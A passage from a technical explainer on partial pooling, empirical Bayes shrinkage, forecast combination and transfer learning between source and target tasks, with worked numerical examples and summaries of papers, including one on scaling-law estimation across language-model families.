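The sum divided by N − 1 estimates τ² + v, so the weight estimates τ²/(τ² + v). With at least four groups, normal errors and the same known v for every group, shrinkage gives a lower expected total squared error than separate estimates, whatever the true slopes are. With three groups, the formula gives a weight of 1, so it does not shrink the estimates.

*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) makes the same point about empirical Bayes more generally. A normal distribution for the true effects is a convenient working model, and shrinkage often remains useful when that model is wrong or when the effects are fixed numbers rather than draws from a population. In the paper's example, the estimated effects of schools on test scores in one North Carolina district have a standard deviation of 0.121 in elementary grades and 0.153 in middle-school grades, with average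 standard errors of 0.052 and 0.035, respectively. A typical school's own estimate would therefore get a weight of about 0.8 in elementary grades and 0.95 in middle-school grades.

A hierarchical model uses the same idea but can also allow for uncertainty about τ. It treats the groups' coefficients as draws from a common distribution, puts priors on that distribution's parameters, and averages over their plausible values. In the eight coaching experiments, the estimate of τ was zero, so empirical Bayes would assign every school the same effect of 7.7 points. But school A's effect would be 9.9 if τ were 5.2, its posterior median, and about 14 if τ were 10. However, Pesaran and colleagues found in simulations that forecasts from a hierarchical model were highly sensitive to the priors.

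Leaving the noise in the observed spread makes the weights on the separate estimates too high. The version of empirical Bayes that Pesaran and colleagues use does this, because its Ω̂ is the raw covariance matrix of the separate estimates. With one slope and n = 20, this raises the weight from 0.31 to about 0.59 and the error from 0.016 to 0.022, hardly better than full pooling. Even if all groups were identical, the weight would be about one half instead of zero.

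Shrinking too little gives up some of the average gain, but almost every group still benefits. With a weight of 0.59, a group does worse than it would with its own estimate alone only if its slope is nearly three standard deviations from the average, which happens to about one group in 300.

Shrunken coefficients understate how much groups differ. At n = 20, the partially pooled slopes have a standard deviation of only 0.08, about half that of the true slopes. If the average slope is 0.2, fewer than one in a hundred partially pooled slopes would be negative, compared with one in eleven true slopes. A boxplot of shrunken slopes is therefore too narrow, and one of separately estimated slopes is too wide. Hull and Kolesár advise estimating the variance of the effects directly, and regressing the unshrunken estimates on group traits to explain the differences.

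### Several coefficients at once

With several coefficients, the weight becomes a matrix:

Wᵢ = Ω(Ω + Vᵢ)⁻¹

where Vᵢ is the sampling covariance matrix of the group's estimates. The partially pooled coefficients are Wᵢbᵢ + (I − Wᵢ)b̄, where b̄ is the plain average of the separate estimates and I is the identity matrix. The matrix allows the amount of shrinkage to depend on which combinations of coefficients a group's data determine well.

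The earlier shop usually cuts prices and advertises in the same weeks, so the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. With 20 observations, inputs of variance one and τ = 0.15 for each coefficient, the data determine the sum of the two coefficients far better than their difference. The matrix therefore keeps 46% of the shop's estimated deviation from the average in the sum, but only 4% in the difference. If one estimate is 0.6 above the average and the other is 0.2 below it, shrinkage moves them to 0.11 and 0.07 above the average. The second deviation changes sign because the errors in the two estimates usually go in opposite directions, so much of the second estimate's shortfall probably comes from the same error that raised the first.

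The next table shows how much error each approach adds to a typical prediction in this example, with many groups and known variances.

| Approach | Added squared error |
|---|---|
| Separate coefficients | 0.100 |
| Pooled coefficients | 0.045 |
| Each coefficient shrunk on its own | 0.039 |
| One weight for both coefficients | 0.031 |
| Weight matrix | 0.025 |

The matrix does best here because Ω is known. In practice, Ω has to be estimated, and for a model with five coefficients it has 15 distinct entries, so a single weight can be safer when there are few groups.

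### Outliers, clusters and unequal precision

Using one weight for all groups works well when most groups differ a little, but badly for a single group that differs a lot. In the earlier example with 49 identical slopes and one that differs by 0.5, τ² is 0.005 and the weight at n = 20 is 0.09. Partial pooling lowers the odd group's squared error from 0.24 under full pooling to 0.20, but an estimate from that group's data alone would have a squared error of 0.05. The average error over all groups is still very low, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A retailer who knows that one shop is unusual, for example because it is in an airport, should leave it out of the common distribution.

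When groups fall into clusters, pulling them all towards one centre is inefficient, but only if the data are good enough to tell the clusters apart. Suppose half the groups have a slope of 0.05 and half 0.35. The standard deviation is again 0.15, so ordinary shrinkage has the same error as before. With many groups, an analyst who knew the two values, but not which group had which, could use the best possible assignment rule to reduce the error from 0.0155 to 0.0152 at n = 20, and from 0.0069 to about 0.0044 at n = 100.

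*Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* estimates from the data which groups form clusters with exactly the same effect. Each group, or cell, contains the units that adopted a policy in one year, as observed in a later year. A Dirichlet process prior assigns a probability to every way of dividing the cells into clusters and favours divisions with few clusters. The method averages over these divisions, so the result does not depend on a single division that may be wrong. In simulations, it cut the sampling variance of the effects by 26% to 52% compared with separate estimates, provided the distinct effects were far enough apart. It found several distinct effects in one of two applications and found full pooling adequate in the other.

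Analysts can also pool different parts of a model to different degrees. In *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, Roshka (2026) forecast a mixed set of 93 quarterly series, such as interest rates and companies' investment. The model used all the series together to estimate how strongly each depends on its own last value, then modelled what was left within blocks of related series. Using blocks raised the out-of-sample R² to 0.677, from 0.630 with a single model for the remainder. Random blocks of the same sizes gave no gain on average, and neither did the real blocks on a more uniform set of 146 firms.

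Groups with unequal amounts of data get different weights, τ²/(τ² + vᵢ), so the noisiest estimates move furthest towards the average. This weighting assumes that the precision of an estimate is unrelated to the true coefficient. Hull and Kolesár point out that better schools may attract more pupils, which makes the estimates of their effects more precise. Small schools would then be worse than average, and shrinkage would make them look better than they are.

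In an extreme case, shrinkage can be worse than separate estimates. Suppose 45 large shops all have a slope of 0.2, which their data determine almost exactly, and five small shops have a slope of 0.7, estimated with a sampling variance of 0.05. Partial pooling doesn't improve the large shops' estimates, which are already precise. It moves the small shops' estimates about two thirds of the way towards an average well below 0.7, doubling their expected squared error from 0.05 to 0.10.

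*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) finds that data often contradict this assumption. It proposes CLOSE, a family of methods that lets the centre and spread of the true values vary with the standard error. In simulations based on a programme that helps families move to neighbourhoods with better prospects for children, CLOSE selected better neighbourhoods than ordinary shrinkage did. The additional gain was often at least as large as the gain from ordinary shrinkage. The problem is likely to arise whenever heterogeneity is correlated with the inputs, because groups with more variable inputs also have more precise slope estimates.

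### Combining forecasts

A forecaster can also leave the coefficients alone and average the two forecasts. Pesaran and colleagues give every group's separate forecast the same weight ω and the pooled forecast the weight 1 − ω. Their Proposition 3 shows that, with many groups, the average squared error is smallest at

ω = (Δ − ψ/n)/(Δ + h/n − 2ψ/n)

Here Δ is the forecast error added by ignoring differences between groups, and h/n is the forecast error added by estimating separate models. The remaining term, ψ, reflects the small-sample bias that separate estimates have when past outcomes are among the predictors. This bias can make the errors of the separate and pooled forecasts correlated. If the predictors are unrelated to the noise in every period, ψ is zero and the weight becomes Δ/(Δ + h/n), which has the same form as τ²/(τ² + v) with forecast errors in place of coefficient errors.

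In a linear model, averaging two forecasts with weight ω gives the same result as averaging each of their coefficients with weight ω. Combining forecasts therefore differs from empirical Bayes mainly in using a single weight for all groups instead of a matrix for each group. The weight on a group's own estimate cannot be higher for groups with precise data, but it does depend on the predictors in the forecast period, unlike the empirical Bayes weights. Combining forecasts also pulls the coefficients towards the pooled model, while empirical Bayes pulls them towards the plain average of the separate coefficients. The pooled coefficients differ from that average if heterogeneity is correlated with the predictors.

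A third option gives each group its own combination weight:

ωᵢ = x′Ωx/(x′(Ω + Vᵢ)x)

where x contains the group's predictors, including a 1 for the intercept. This weight rises when the group's data determine the forecast well. With a single coefficient it is identical to the empirical Bayes weight. Its derivation assumes that coefficient differences are unrelated to the predictors.

In the 100-group simulations described earlier, all three methods protected against the pooled model's worst results. The table shows each method's average squared error relative to separate models at n = 20, with predictors one standard deviation from their mean.

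| What differs between groups | Pooled | Empirical Bayes | Common weight | Weight for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 0.744 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Intercepts, moderate slope differences | 0.867 | 0.849 | 0.832 | 0.808 |
| Intercepts, strong slope differences | 1.049 | 0.881 | 0.855 | 0.786 |

Full pooling is best when only the intercepts differ, and the intermediate methods are best when the slopes differ too. At n = 100, the intermediate methods' ratios lie between 0.979 and 0.995, while the pooled model's range from 1.065 to 1.572. Partial pooling helps little with such long records, but it does no harm.

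### House prices and consumer prices

Pesaran and colleagues then forecast two sets of real-world series, with each model using the previous 60 observations. The first set is the quarterly change in real house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, forecast from 1991 to early 2023. The predictors are last quarter's changes in the area itself, in neighbouring areas, in the region and in the country. The second set is the 187 components of US consumer prices, forecast monthly from 1973 to 2022. The table compares the methods with separate models.

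| Method | House prices: average error | House prices: series improved | Consumer prices: average error | Consumer prices: series improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −8% | 61% | −12% | 44% |
| Fixed effects | −6% | 59% | −12% | 51% |
| Empirical Bayes | −10% | 94% | −11% | 98% |
| Combination, common weight | −8% | 94% | −7% | 73% |
| Combination, weight for each group | −8% | 94% | −10% | 97% |

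For consumer prices, pooling has a slightly lower average error than empirical Bayes, but it makes most of the individual forecasts worse than those from separate models, while empirical Bayes improves nearly all of them. In tests on each series, the pooled forecasts are significantly better than the separate ones for 35 components and significantly worse for 60. The empirical Bayes forecasts are significantly better for 134 components and significantly worse for none. For house prices, pooling is significantly better than separate models in 60 areas and significantly worse in 6, and empirical Bayes is significantly better in 209 and significantly worse in 2.

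The success rates are probably high partly because the weights are cautious. As the one-slope example showed, using the raw spread for Ω̂ keeps the weight on a group's own estimate above one half, and at such weights the error falls slightly for nearly every group. A better estimate of Ω might lower the average error further but raise the error for a few more series.

The common weight works as well as the others for cities but much less well for consumer prices, where it improves only 73% of the series. Consumer-price components probably differ more in noise than cities do, with fuel prices jumping from month to month and rents rising smoothly. A weight that suits the average component would then pull the smooth series too far towards the pooled forecast. The two methods that adjust to each series' noise avoid this.

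The gains come mostly from periods when the predictors are far from their mean. When they are near it, empirical Bayes lowers the error by about 5% for house prices and 1% for consumer prices, and it improves only 52% and 65% of the series, respectively. Separate models have the least estimation error near the mean, so pooling has less of it to remove.

### Choosing products in clothing stores

The study by Bekci and colleagues extends partial pooling to a nonlinear model. In a multinomial logit model, the probability that a customer picks a product depends on its own features and on those of the alternatives, and each store has its own coefficients for these features. The partially pooled coefficients are

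(1 − u) × the store's own estimate + u × the estimate from all the other stores

Leaving the store itself out of the second estimate makes the errors of the two estimates independent. Since u is the weight on the other stores, it is the counterpart of 1 − w. Up to constants, the recommended value is

u = (k/n)/(k/n + Dᵢ²)

where k/n is the order of the sampling variance and Dᵢ is the distance between store i's true coefficients and those that fit the other stores. A store borrows more when it has few sales or resembles the rest of the chain.

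Because the model is nonlinear, the error does not split exactly into squared bias and variance. The formula that balances the two is accurate only near the true coefficients, and a large u can move the estimate too far from them. Bekci and colleagues therefore replace the formula's weight r with the smaller weight r/(1 + r), which lowers 0.1 only to 0.09 but lowers 0.5 to 0.33. They prove that the reduced weight improves on separate estimation when differences between stores are moderate and the sample is large enough relative to k.

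Dᵢ is hard to estimate because the measured distance between the store's estimate and the others' includes sampling error. Even a store identical to the rest therefore appears different, and its estimate draws too little on their data. More data per store does not fix this, because the true sampling variance shrinks along with the error in the measured distance. An alternative is to choose u by cross-validation, trying many values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out sales.

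In simulations with ten stores, 15 products and seven coefficients, the researchers measured how much revenue or profit a store would lose by choosing products or prices from the estimated model instead of the true one. With 50 customers per store, the pooled model lost less than separate models when stores were similar and more when they were very different. Partial pooling generally stayed close to the better of the two, and could beat both when the differences were moderate. With the differences between stores held fixed, raising the number of customers from 30 to 500 sharply reduced the losses of separate models but hardly changed those of the pooled model. Partial pooling with a weight calculated from the true coefficients beat both methods at every sample size, and weights estimated from data did nearly as well.

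The European retailer's data cover five types of women's clothing over 53 weeks. Each model was fitted to eight weeks of sales and ranked the products in stock two to four weeks later. Its score is the share of actual revenue that came from the top 20% of its list. Across types of clothing and sales volumes, the average score was 36.8% for partial pooling, 34.1% for separate models and 33.7% for the pooled model. When the scores are averaged over individual store-weeks, partial pooling beats separate models by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 3.1) and the pooled model by 3.1 points (2.6 to 3.7), which are the gains reported earlier.

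| Recent sales in the store | Gain over separate models | Gain over the pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Medium | 3.6 points | 2.9 points |
| High | 3.0 points | 3.3 points |

Stores with the fewest sales gained least over separate models, and the interval for their gain includes zero, although the formula for u suggests they should gain most. Bekci and colleagues suggest that these stores also stock fewer products, which makes the ranking easier. The gain depends on the amount of data relative to the difficulty of the problem.

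Part of the gain may come from how the weight u was chosen. For each store, the researchers picked the u that captured the most revenue in two extra weeks between the training and test periods. The separate and pooled models did not use those weeks. Letting all three methods learn from the same ten weeks would better isolate the benefit of partial pooling.

### What an optimal rate leaves open

The theorem of Chen and colleagues seems to make all these weights unnecessary, because for groups of similar size either the pooled model or separate models always have the best possible worst-case error rate. Statisticians call such a method minimax optimal in rate. If R² is an upper limit on the squared distance between any group's true parameters and the common centre, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than

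min(R², 1/n) + 1/(Nn)

The pooled model achieves an error of R² + 1/(Nn), and separate models achieve 1/n. An analyst can choose between them without knowing R by fitting both and keeping the one with the lower error on test data.

With one slope and many groups, the error of partial pooling is τ²v/(τ² + v), which is never less than half the smaller of τ² and v. Weighting therefore cannot improve the rate. It can at most halve the error, which happens at the break-even point, where τ² = v. For a retailer with a separate model for each shop, halving the error is equivalent to doubling the length of every shop's records.

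With several coefficients, the factor can be larger. Suppose a model has five uncorrelated inputs of variance one, each group has 100 observations, and only one coefficient differs between groups, with τ = 0.3. Separate models add 0.05 to the squared prediction error, and the pooled model adds 0.09. Partial pooling with the correct Ω shares the four equal coefficients and adds only 0.009, less than a fifth of what separate models add. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds for the least favourable pattern of differences rather than the pattern in a particular dataset, and in which the number of coefficients is treated as a constant.

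The rate is also no reason to choose between one global model and separate models instead of partially pooling them. One common form of partial pooling adds a penalty to each group's loss, equal to (λ/2) × the squared distance between the group's parameters and a shared centre. At λ = 0 the models are separate, and as λ grows they merge. Chen and colleagues conjectured, but could not show, that this method reaches the best rate at intermediate levels of heterogeneity. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) proved it for smooth, strongly convex losses and a suitable λ.

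In the one-slope model, with a loss of half the mean squared error, the penalty gives a group's own estimate the weight s²/(s² + λ). This equals τ²/(τ² + v) when

λ = σ²/(nτ²)

or 2.2 at n = 20 and 0.44 at n = 100 in the running example. When groups differ by more than about 1/√n, the proof by Yu and colleagues allows any λ up to a limit of the same form, with R² in the place of τ². All of these values have the optimal rate, including some so small that the models are practically separate. The rate therefore gives only a range for λ, and the analyst has to find the best value within it from estimates of τ² and v or from held-out data.

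Chen and colleagues recommend the two simple models only as a starting point for finding better methods. For the clothing retailer, choosing between them would have gained very little, while partial pooling was clearly better than both.

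## Borrowing from a source task to help a target task

Analysts often care about only one group. A retail chain may have 20 weeks of sales from a new shop (the target) and years of sales from an older shop in another town (the source). Only errors at the new shop matter, so the average error over both shops is the wrong measure. If the source has far more data than the target, a pooled fit also mostly follows the source.

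### The source's share of the data

Suppose the target has n observations and the source has m. Both shops have the same noise variance and the same variation in prices, and each keeps its own intercept. The pooled slope is then an average of the two separate slopes, weighted by the amount of data:

pooled slope = (n × target's slope + m × source's slope)/(n + m)

If the true slopes differ by δ, and q = m/(n + m) is the source's share of the data, the pooled slope has a bias of qδ. Its expected squared error for the target is

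q²δ² + (1 − q)v

where v is the sampling variance of the target's own slope. Pooling has the smaller error exactly when qδ² is below v. The table uses 20 target observations and σ = s = 1, so v is 0.05.

| Source observations | Source's share | Error if δ = 0.2 | Error if δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| 25 | 56% | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 180 | 90% | 0.037 | 0.078 |
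| 1,980 | 99% | 0.040 | 0.089 |

When δ is 0.3, source data helps only up to 25 observations, and 180 observations raise the error more than 50% above its level with no source data. When δ is 0.2, δ² is below v, so pooling helps however large the source is, though 1,980 source observations help less than 25 do.

### Three regimes

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers*, extend this calculation to regressions with many inputs. They measure the difference between the tasks by μ, where 2μ² is the average squared distance between the two sets of coefficients. With k uncorrelated inputs of variance one, fitting the target alone adds about σ²k/(n − k) to its squared prediction error. The pooled fit adds about

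σ²k/(n + m − k) + 2μ²[q² + q(1 − q)k/(n + m − k)]

The first term is variance and the rest is squared bias. The bias is a little larger than you would expect from the source's share alone, because by chance the source influences some combinations of coefficients more than others.

Their main example has 100 inputs, 300 target rows and σ = 1/2, so fitting the target alone adds 0.125. The table gives the corresponding figures for the pooled fit, calculated from the formula.

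| Source rows | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.35 | μ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| 300 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.172 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.169 | 0.266 |
| Unlimited | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.405 |

Pooling always helps if 2μ² is at most σ²k/(n − k), which here means μ up to 0.25. With unlimited source data, the pooled fit reproduces the source's true coefficients, and their error on the target is 2μ². The condition therefore holds when the source's true coefficients predict the target at least as well as the target's own estimates. This condition resembles the break-even point for equal groups, but with a single source there are no other groups to average out its peculiarities.

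Each source row has noise of variance σ², plus a misfit of variance 2μ² because it follows different coefficients. Adding any number of source rows does harm if 2μ² is at least σ²n/(n − k). In this example, that means a misfit variance of at least 1.5 times the noise variance, or μ above about 0.43.

Between the two thresholds, pooling helps only up to a certain amount of source data, about 836 rows for μ = 0.3 and 319 for μ = 0.35. The error is lowest with much less source data, about 200 rows for μ = 0.3.

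The simulated errors match these thresholds. With up to 1,000 source rows, the error for μ = 0.2 stays below the target-only error, the errors for 0.3 and 0.35 cross it, and the error for 0.45 stays above it. The introduction of the 2025 paper groups 0.2 with the values that turn harmful, which contradicts the formula. The exact thresholds assume normally distributed inputs with the same covariances in both tasks, equal noise, and at least three target rows per input.

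A simple remedy is to add source data gradually and stop when predictions for the target get worse. If the first source rows already make them worse, the analyst drops the source. Yang and colleagues prove that choosing between the pooled fit and the target-only fit in this way achieves the best possible worst-case rate.

### Tests on text

The 2021 version of the paper also includes tests with neural networks, which the 2025 version omits. Yang and colleagues used six text datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or what type of question someone is asking. The tasks shared a layer that turns text into features, and each had its own output layer. With 1,000 target examples, accuracy on the target task rose and then fell as the number of source examples grew from 100 to 3,000, as in the linear model.

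They then added source data in stages on all 15 pairs of tasks. Training stopped when validation accuracy fell or reached that of a network trained on the target alone. This took 30% to 35% of the computing that ordinary joint training needed and gave the same accuracy on the target. The experiment provides little evidence that stopping early makes the final model more accurate, partly because training could stop as soon as it matched target-only accuracy.

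Networks like these need features that suit both tasks, but the tasks can have different coefficients because each has its own output layer. *Features Are Fate* gives theoretical results, including for deep linear networks, in which transfer beats training from scratch when the features learned on the source represent the target task well.

### Different inputs or different relations

The thresholds above apply to model shift. Under pure covariate shift, pooling adds no bias in a correctly specified linear model, so it always reduces the expected error, by an amount that depends on the inputs.

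Suppose that in the source, half of the 100 inputs have four times the standard deviation they have in the target, and the other half have a quarter of it. The formula in the 2025 paper gives these errors for the earlier example with equal coefficients.

| Source rows | Source inputs vary as in the target | Source inputs vary differently |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.040 |

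A small source helps more when its inputs vary differently from the target's, because it determines half of the coefficients very well and the target's own data cover the rest. A large source helps less when its inputs vary differently, because the target has too few rows to make up for the inputs that hardly vary in the source. All four errors are well below the 0.125 from fitting the target alone. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that when some of the source's variances are multiplied and others divided by matching factors, the shift can only help if the source is smaller than the target and can only hurt if it is larger.

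When the source and target coefficients are nearly but not exactly equal, whether transfer helps the target can depend on how their inputs differ. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, simulated a target and two possible sources. The sources had the same coefficients as each other, and these pointed in almost the same direction as the target's (cosine similarity about 0.96). The source whose inputs varied in the same directions as the target's improved predictions for the target. The other source, whose inputs varied mainly in different directions, made those predictions worse until it had many more samples.

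Here, a small source sample hurt the target task and a large one helped it, the opposite of the pattern under model shift alone. The source inputs hardly varied in the directions that mattered most to the target, so estimating the coefficients in those directions well took a large sample.

Wu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to insert a trainable matrix before the shared part of the network to align the tasks' inputs. It raised the average score on five language-understanding tasks by 2.35% over a standard model of the time. In the 2021 text tests, it raised accuracy by up to 4% when the source was three times as large as the target, and by less when the source was smaller.

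An analyst can't always tell the two kinds of shift apart. When the model has the wrong form, as with the straight lines in the x² example, covariate shift looks like model shift and does the same harm to a pooled fit.

### Pooling or averaging when coefficients are shared

An analyst with several sources could also fit one model to each and average the models' predictions, which statisticians call ensembling. Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, compare ensembling with pooling when all groups share the same coefficients and differ only in the average values of their inputs. They use ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero by an amount the analyst tunes.

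For two groups with uncorrelated inputs and many small random coefficients, a well-tuned pooled model provably has a smaller error than the best weighted average of well-tuned separate models. In simulations with two groups of 1,000 observations and 250 to 6,000 inputs, the weighted average's error was 1.06 to 1.62 times the pooled model's.

In ordinary least squares, averaging two separate fits gives a larger error than one pooled fit because each separate fit has to estimate every coefficient from half of the data. With n observations divided equally between two groups, k inputs and noise variance σ², the error is σ²k/(n − 2k) for the average and σ²k/(n − k) for the pooled fit. With 2,000 observations and 500 inputs, averaging makes the error 50% larger. The loss comes from dividing the data and has little to do with the groups themselves. Ramchandran and Mukherjee got the same results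 when they split the data at random instead of by group.

Without the ridge penalty, ensembles sometimes did better than the pooled model, most clearly when the number of inputs was close to the total number of observations. The pooled fit is then extremely unstable, while the separate models have so many more inputs than observations that their minimum-norm solutions are more stable. Tuning the penalty removed this advantage.

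This result depends on the groups sharing coefficients. In that case, pooling has no bias from differences between groups, so the ensemble does worse because of its extra variance. If the coefficients differ, a pooled fit gives a large source a large weight even when the source is misleading, whereas combining separate estimates allows a smaller weight. In the one-slope example with 180 source observations and δ = 0.3, the pooled slope has an error of 0.078, compared with 0.033 for the best weighted average of the two separate slopes.

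### Weighting the source

The weight on the source's slope that gives this result is

v/(v + δ² + u)

where u is the sampling variance of the source's slope. In the example it is 0.34, although the source supplies 90% of the data. However large the source becomes, it is worth at most σ²/(s²δ²) target observations, which is 11 here. With this weight, extra source data can't make the expected error worse.

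The same reasoning applies to the regression with 100 inputs. With 1,000 source rows and μ = 0.3, weighting the two separate fits optimally would lower the error from 0.130 to about 0.078. At μ = 0.45, where ordinary pooling always harms, it would lower the error from 0.266 to about 0.097, also below the 0.125 from fitting the target alone. The harmful regime therefore arises because ordinary pooling counts every row equally, and a distant source can still contain useful information.

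In *Transfer Learning for Ridge Regression with Random Coefficients*, Zhang and Li derive optimal weights for source data in ridge regression. They report that their methods consistently predicted blood-lipid traits, and colorectal cancer from gut bacteria, better than ridge regression on the target alone or on the pooled data. Yang and colleagues kept the joint fit but added task weights and a ridge penalty, both chosen on validation data. In simulations with 50 inputs and 100 rows per task, this gave lower error than fitting the target alone or averaging two separate fits.

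For classification, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) gave an influential bound in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. The learner minimises α times the error rate on the target data plus 1 − α times the error rate on the source data. Without constants and logarithms, the bound on how far the resulting classifier falls short of the best one for the target is

√d × √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) + (1 − α)A

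where d measures how flexible the set of possible classifiers is. The first term is estimation error, which is smallest when every observation counts equally. The second is the cost of using a different task, and it shrinks as the target's weight rises.

The discrepancy A has one part for covariate shift and one for model shift. The first measures how much more often two classifiers from the set can disagree on one task's inputs than on the other's. The second is the lowest sum of error rates on the two tasks that a single classifier from the set can achieve, so it is small when one classifier works well for both.

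Minimising the bound gives α = 1, meaning no source data, once the target has more than about d/A² observations. The squared-error formula never gives a source a weight of exactly zero, because a small weight adds very little squared bias. In the bound, the mismatch term is proportional to the weight, so even a small weight can increase the bound overall. Yang and colleagues point out that an upper bound of this kind can't establish when transfer turns negative, because the actual error may be much lower than the bound.

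### Estimating the difference

All these weights depend on how much the tasks differ, which an analyst has to estimate from the target's scarce data. In the one-slope example, the estimated difference between the two slopes has a standard error of at least 0.22, however large the source is, so a true difference of 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero. With 100 coefficients, the overall distance is easier to estimate because every coefficient provides some evidence. In the example with 300 target rows and a large source, a squared distance of 0.18 could be estimated with a standard error of roughly 0.04.

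Another approach starts from the source's coefficients and uses the target data to correct them. This works best if the correction is simpler than the full model. The *TransFusion* method (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is designed for targets with far more inputs than observations. It assumes that only a few inputs matter for the target and that the sum of the absolute differences between each source's coefficients and the target's is small.

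The method first fits all tasks jointly, with a penalty on the size of the target's coefficients and on each source's departures from them. It then averages the fitted coefficients over tasks, weighted by sample size. The departures largely cancel in this average if they are in different directions, but they bias it if they are all in the same direction. The method then estimates a correction for this bias from the target data alone, again with a penalty that keeps most of the correction at zero.

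Up to constant factors, the squared error of the corrected coefficients is

(r log k)/(total observations) + the smaller of h√(log k/n) and h²

where r is the number of inputs that matter and h is the average size of the differences. A penalised fit to the target alone has an error of the order of (r log k)/n. For example, with 1,000 inputs of which ten matter, 100 target observations, five sources of 1,000 observations each and h = 0.3, the formulas give about 0.09 with the sources and 0.69 without them. These figures show only the order of the gain, since the constants could be quite different. The theory allows the inputs' covariances to differ between tasks, so the method can handle model shift and covariate shift at once.

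A softer version penalises the squared distance between the two tasks' coefficients, which is the form of partial pooling described in the previous section. Yang and colleagues find in simulations that this penalty reduces the harm from a distant source task, much as using less source data does.

Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2026), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, give a more general account of negative transfer, first posted in 2025. One of their examples is a hospital that can train a model on plentiful data from other places or on scarce data of its own. They bound the gap between the predicted and true distributions by a margin for variation between target tasks plus three terms:

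- the limits of the model, meaning how far its best version is from the source data
- the scarcity of data, meaning how far the fitted model is from that best version
- the shift from the source distribution to the target distribution

The bound adds the distance from the fitted model to the source and the distance from the source to the target, and this total can be much larger than the direct distance from the model to the target. The gap is largest under negative transfer, which Sloman and colleagues define as occurring when models closer to the source make larger errors on the target. They conclude that their bound is least informative for the learners who most need help. In their experiments with a small dataset of iris flowers, the bound almost always held but was often far above the actual error. The size of the shift between source and target is also unknown without data from the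 target, so a hospital that wants to know whether outside data helps still has to test on its own patients.

### Scaling laws across model families

Developers of language models borrow from source tasks when they forecast how well a large model will perform before paying to train it. Their forecasts use scaling laws, often of the form

loss = E + A/(parameters)ᵃ + B/(training tokens)ᵇ

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and tokens are words or pieces of words. The constants E, A, B, a and b have to be estimated from smaller models. A family is a set of models that a developer built in the same way at different sizes. A new family with one or two small models is the target, and older families with many models are the sources.

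In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected results for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. Model families differed in how they scaled, but often so little that the behaviour of a larger model in a new family could be predicted from a single model in that family and scaling parameters from other families. Roughly, the single model is used to estimate how good the new family is, and the other families to estimate how fast models improve with size.

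Whether to borrow the exponent a depends on the same two variances as before. Suppose a developer has two small models from a new family, one twice as large as the other, and knows the size-dependent part of each model's loss to within 2%. An estimate of a from these two models has a standard error of about 0.04. If the developer can instead average the exponents of many older families, borrowing that average is more accurate when the standard deviation of exponents between families is below 0.04. An error in the exponent has a larger effect on forecasts for larger models. For a model 100 times larger, an error of 0.04 changes the predicted size-dependent loss by about 20%.

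In *Sloth*, a scaling law for scores on several benchmarks, Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) state explicitly what model families share. They assume that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning, explain the scores. Each skill depends on the logarithms of model size and training tokens and on the product of those logarithms, with the same coefficients for every family. Each family has its own intercept, which represents how efficiently it turns size and data into skill. This is a fixed-effects model, with the same strength and weakness as in the coffee example. One model from a new family is enough to estimate its intercept, but the forecasts will be wrong if that family improves with size at an unusual rate.

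Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that the training data largely determined how a model's loss on one dataset related to its loss on another. Model size, tokenizer and even architecture had little effect. For forecasts of this kind, an older model family with the same training data but a different architecture may therefore be a better source than one with the same architecture but different data. A developer who changes the training data has more reason to train several small models of the new family before relying on old ones.

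## Groups never seen, and checks on held-out data

When the coffee chain opens a fourth shop, it has no sales there to estimate a price response from, so every method has to predict from the other three. Partial pooling has no separate estimate to weight, so its forecast for the new shop is an average over the old ones. More data from the old shops make that average more precise but don't show how far the new shop's response is from it.

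### The error floor

For a new group with inputs x, including a 1 for the intercept, the expected squared error is

σ² + x′Ωx + x′Cx

where C is the sampling covariance matrix of the estimated average coefficients. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, derive this split for hospitals that supplied no data. The last term shrinks towards zero as the number of old groups grows. The first two are a floor that no amount of data from the old groups can lower, as long as the model gives every group the same coefficients.

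In the one-slope example, the pooled slope has an expected squared error of τ²(1 + 1/N) + v/N for a new group. For a known group the first term is τ²(1 − 1/N), because the group's own slope is part of the average. With 50 groups, 20 observations in each and τ = 0.15, the errors are 0.024 and 0.023, so the pooled slope is hardly worse for a new group. But only a known group has its own data, which can be used to improve on the pooled slope.

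Differences in level usually matter more. The three coffee shops' average sales have a variance of about 395, and noise accounts for only 5 of that. A forecast of the fourth shop's sales at the mean price of €4 has an expected squared error of roughly 540: 16 from noise, 390 because the new shop's level is unknown, and most of the rest because the average comes from only three shops. For a shop with three weeks of its own sales, the expected squared error is 21.

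Sloman and colleagues prove a more general version. Even if a learner knows the average of the source tasks exactly and the new task comes from the same population, the probability that its error exceeds a margin α is bounded only by V/α², where V measures how much the tasks vary.

### Few groups or few rows

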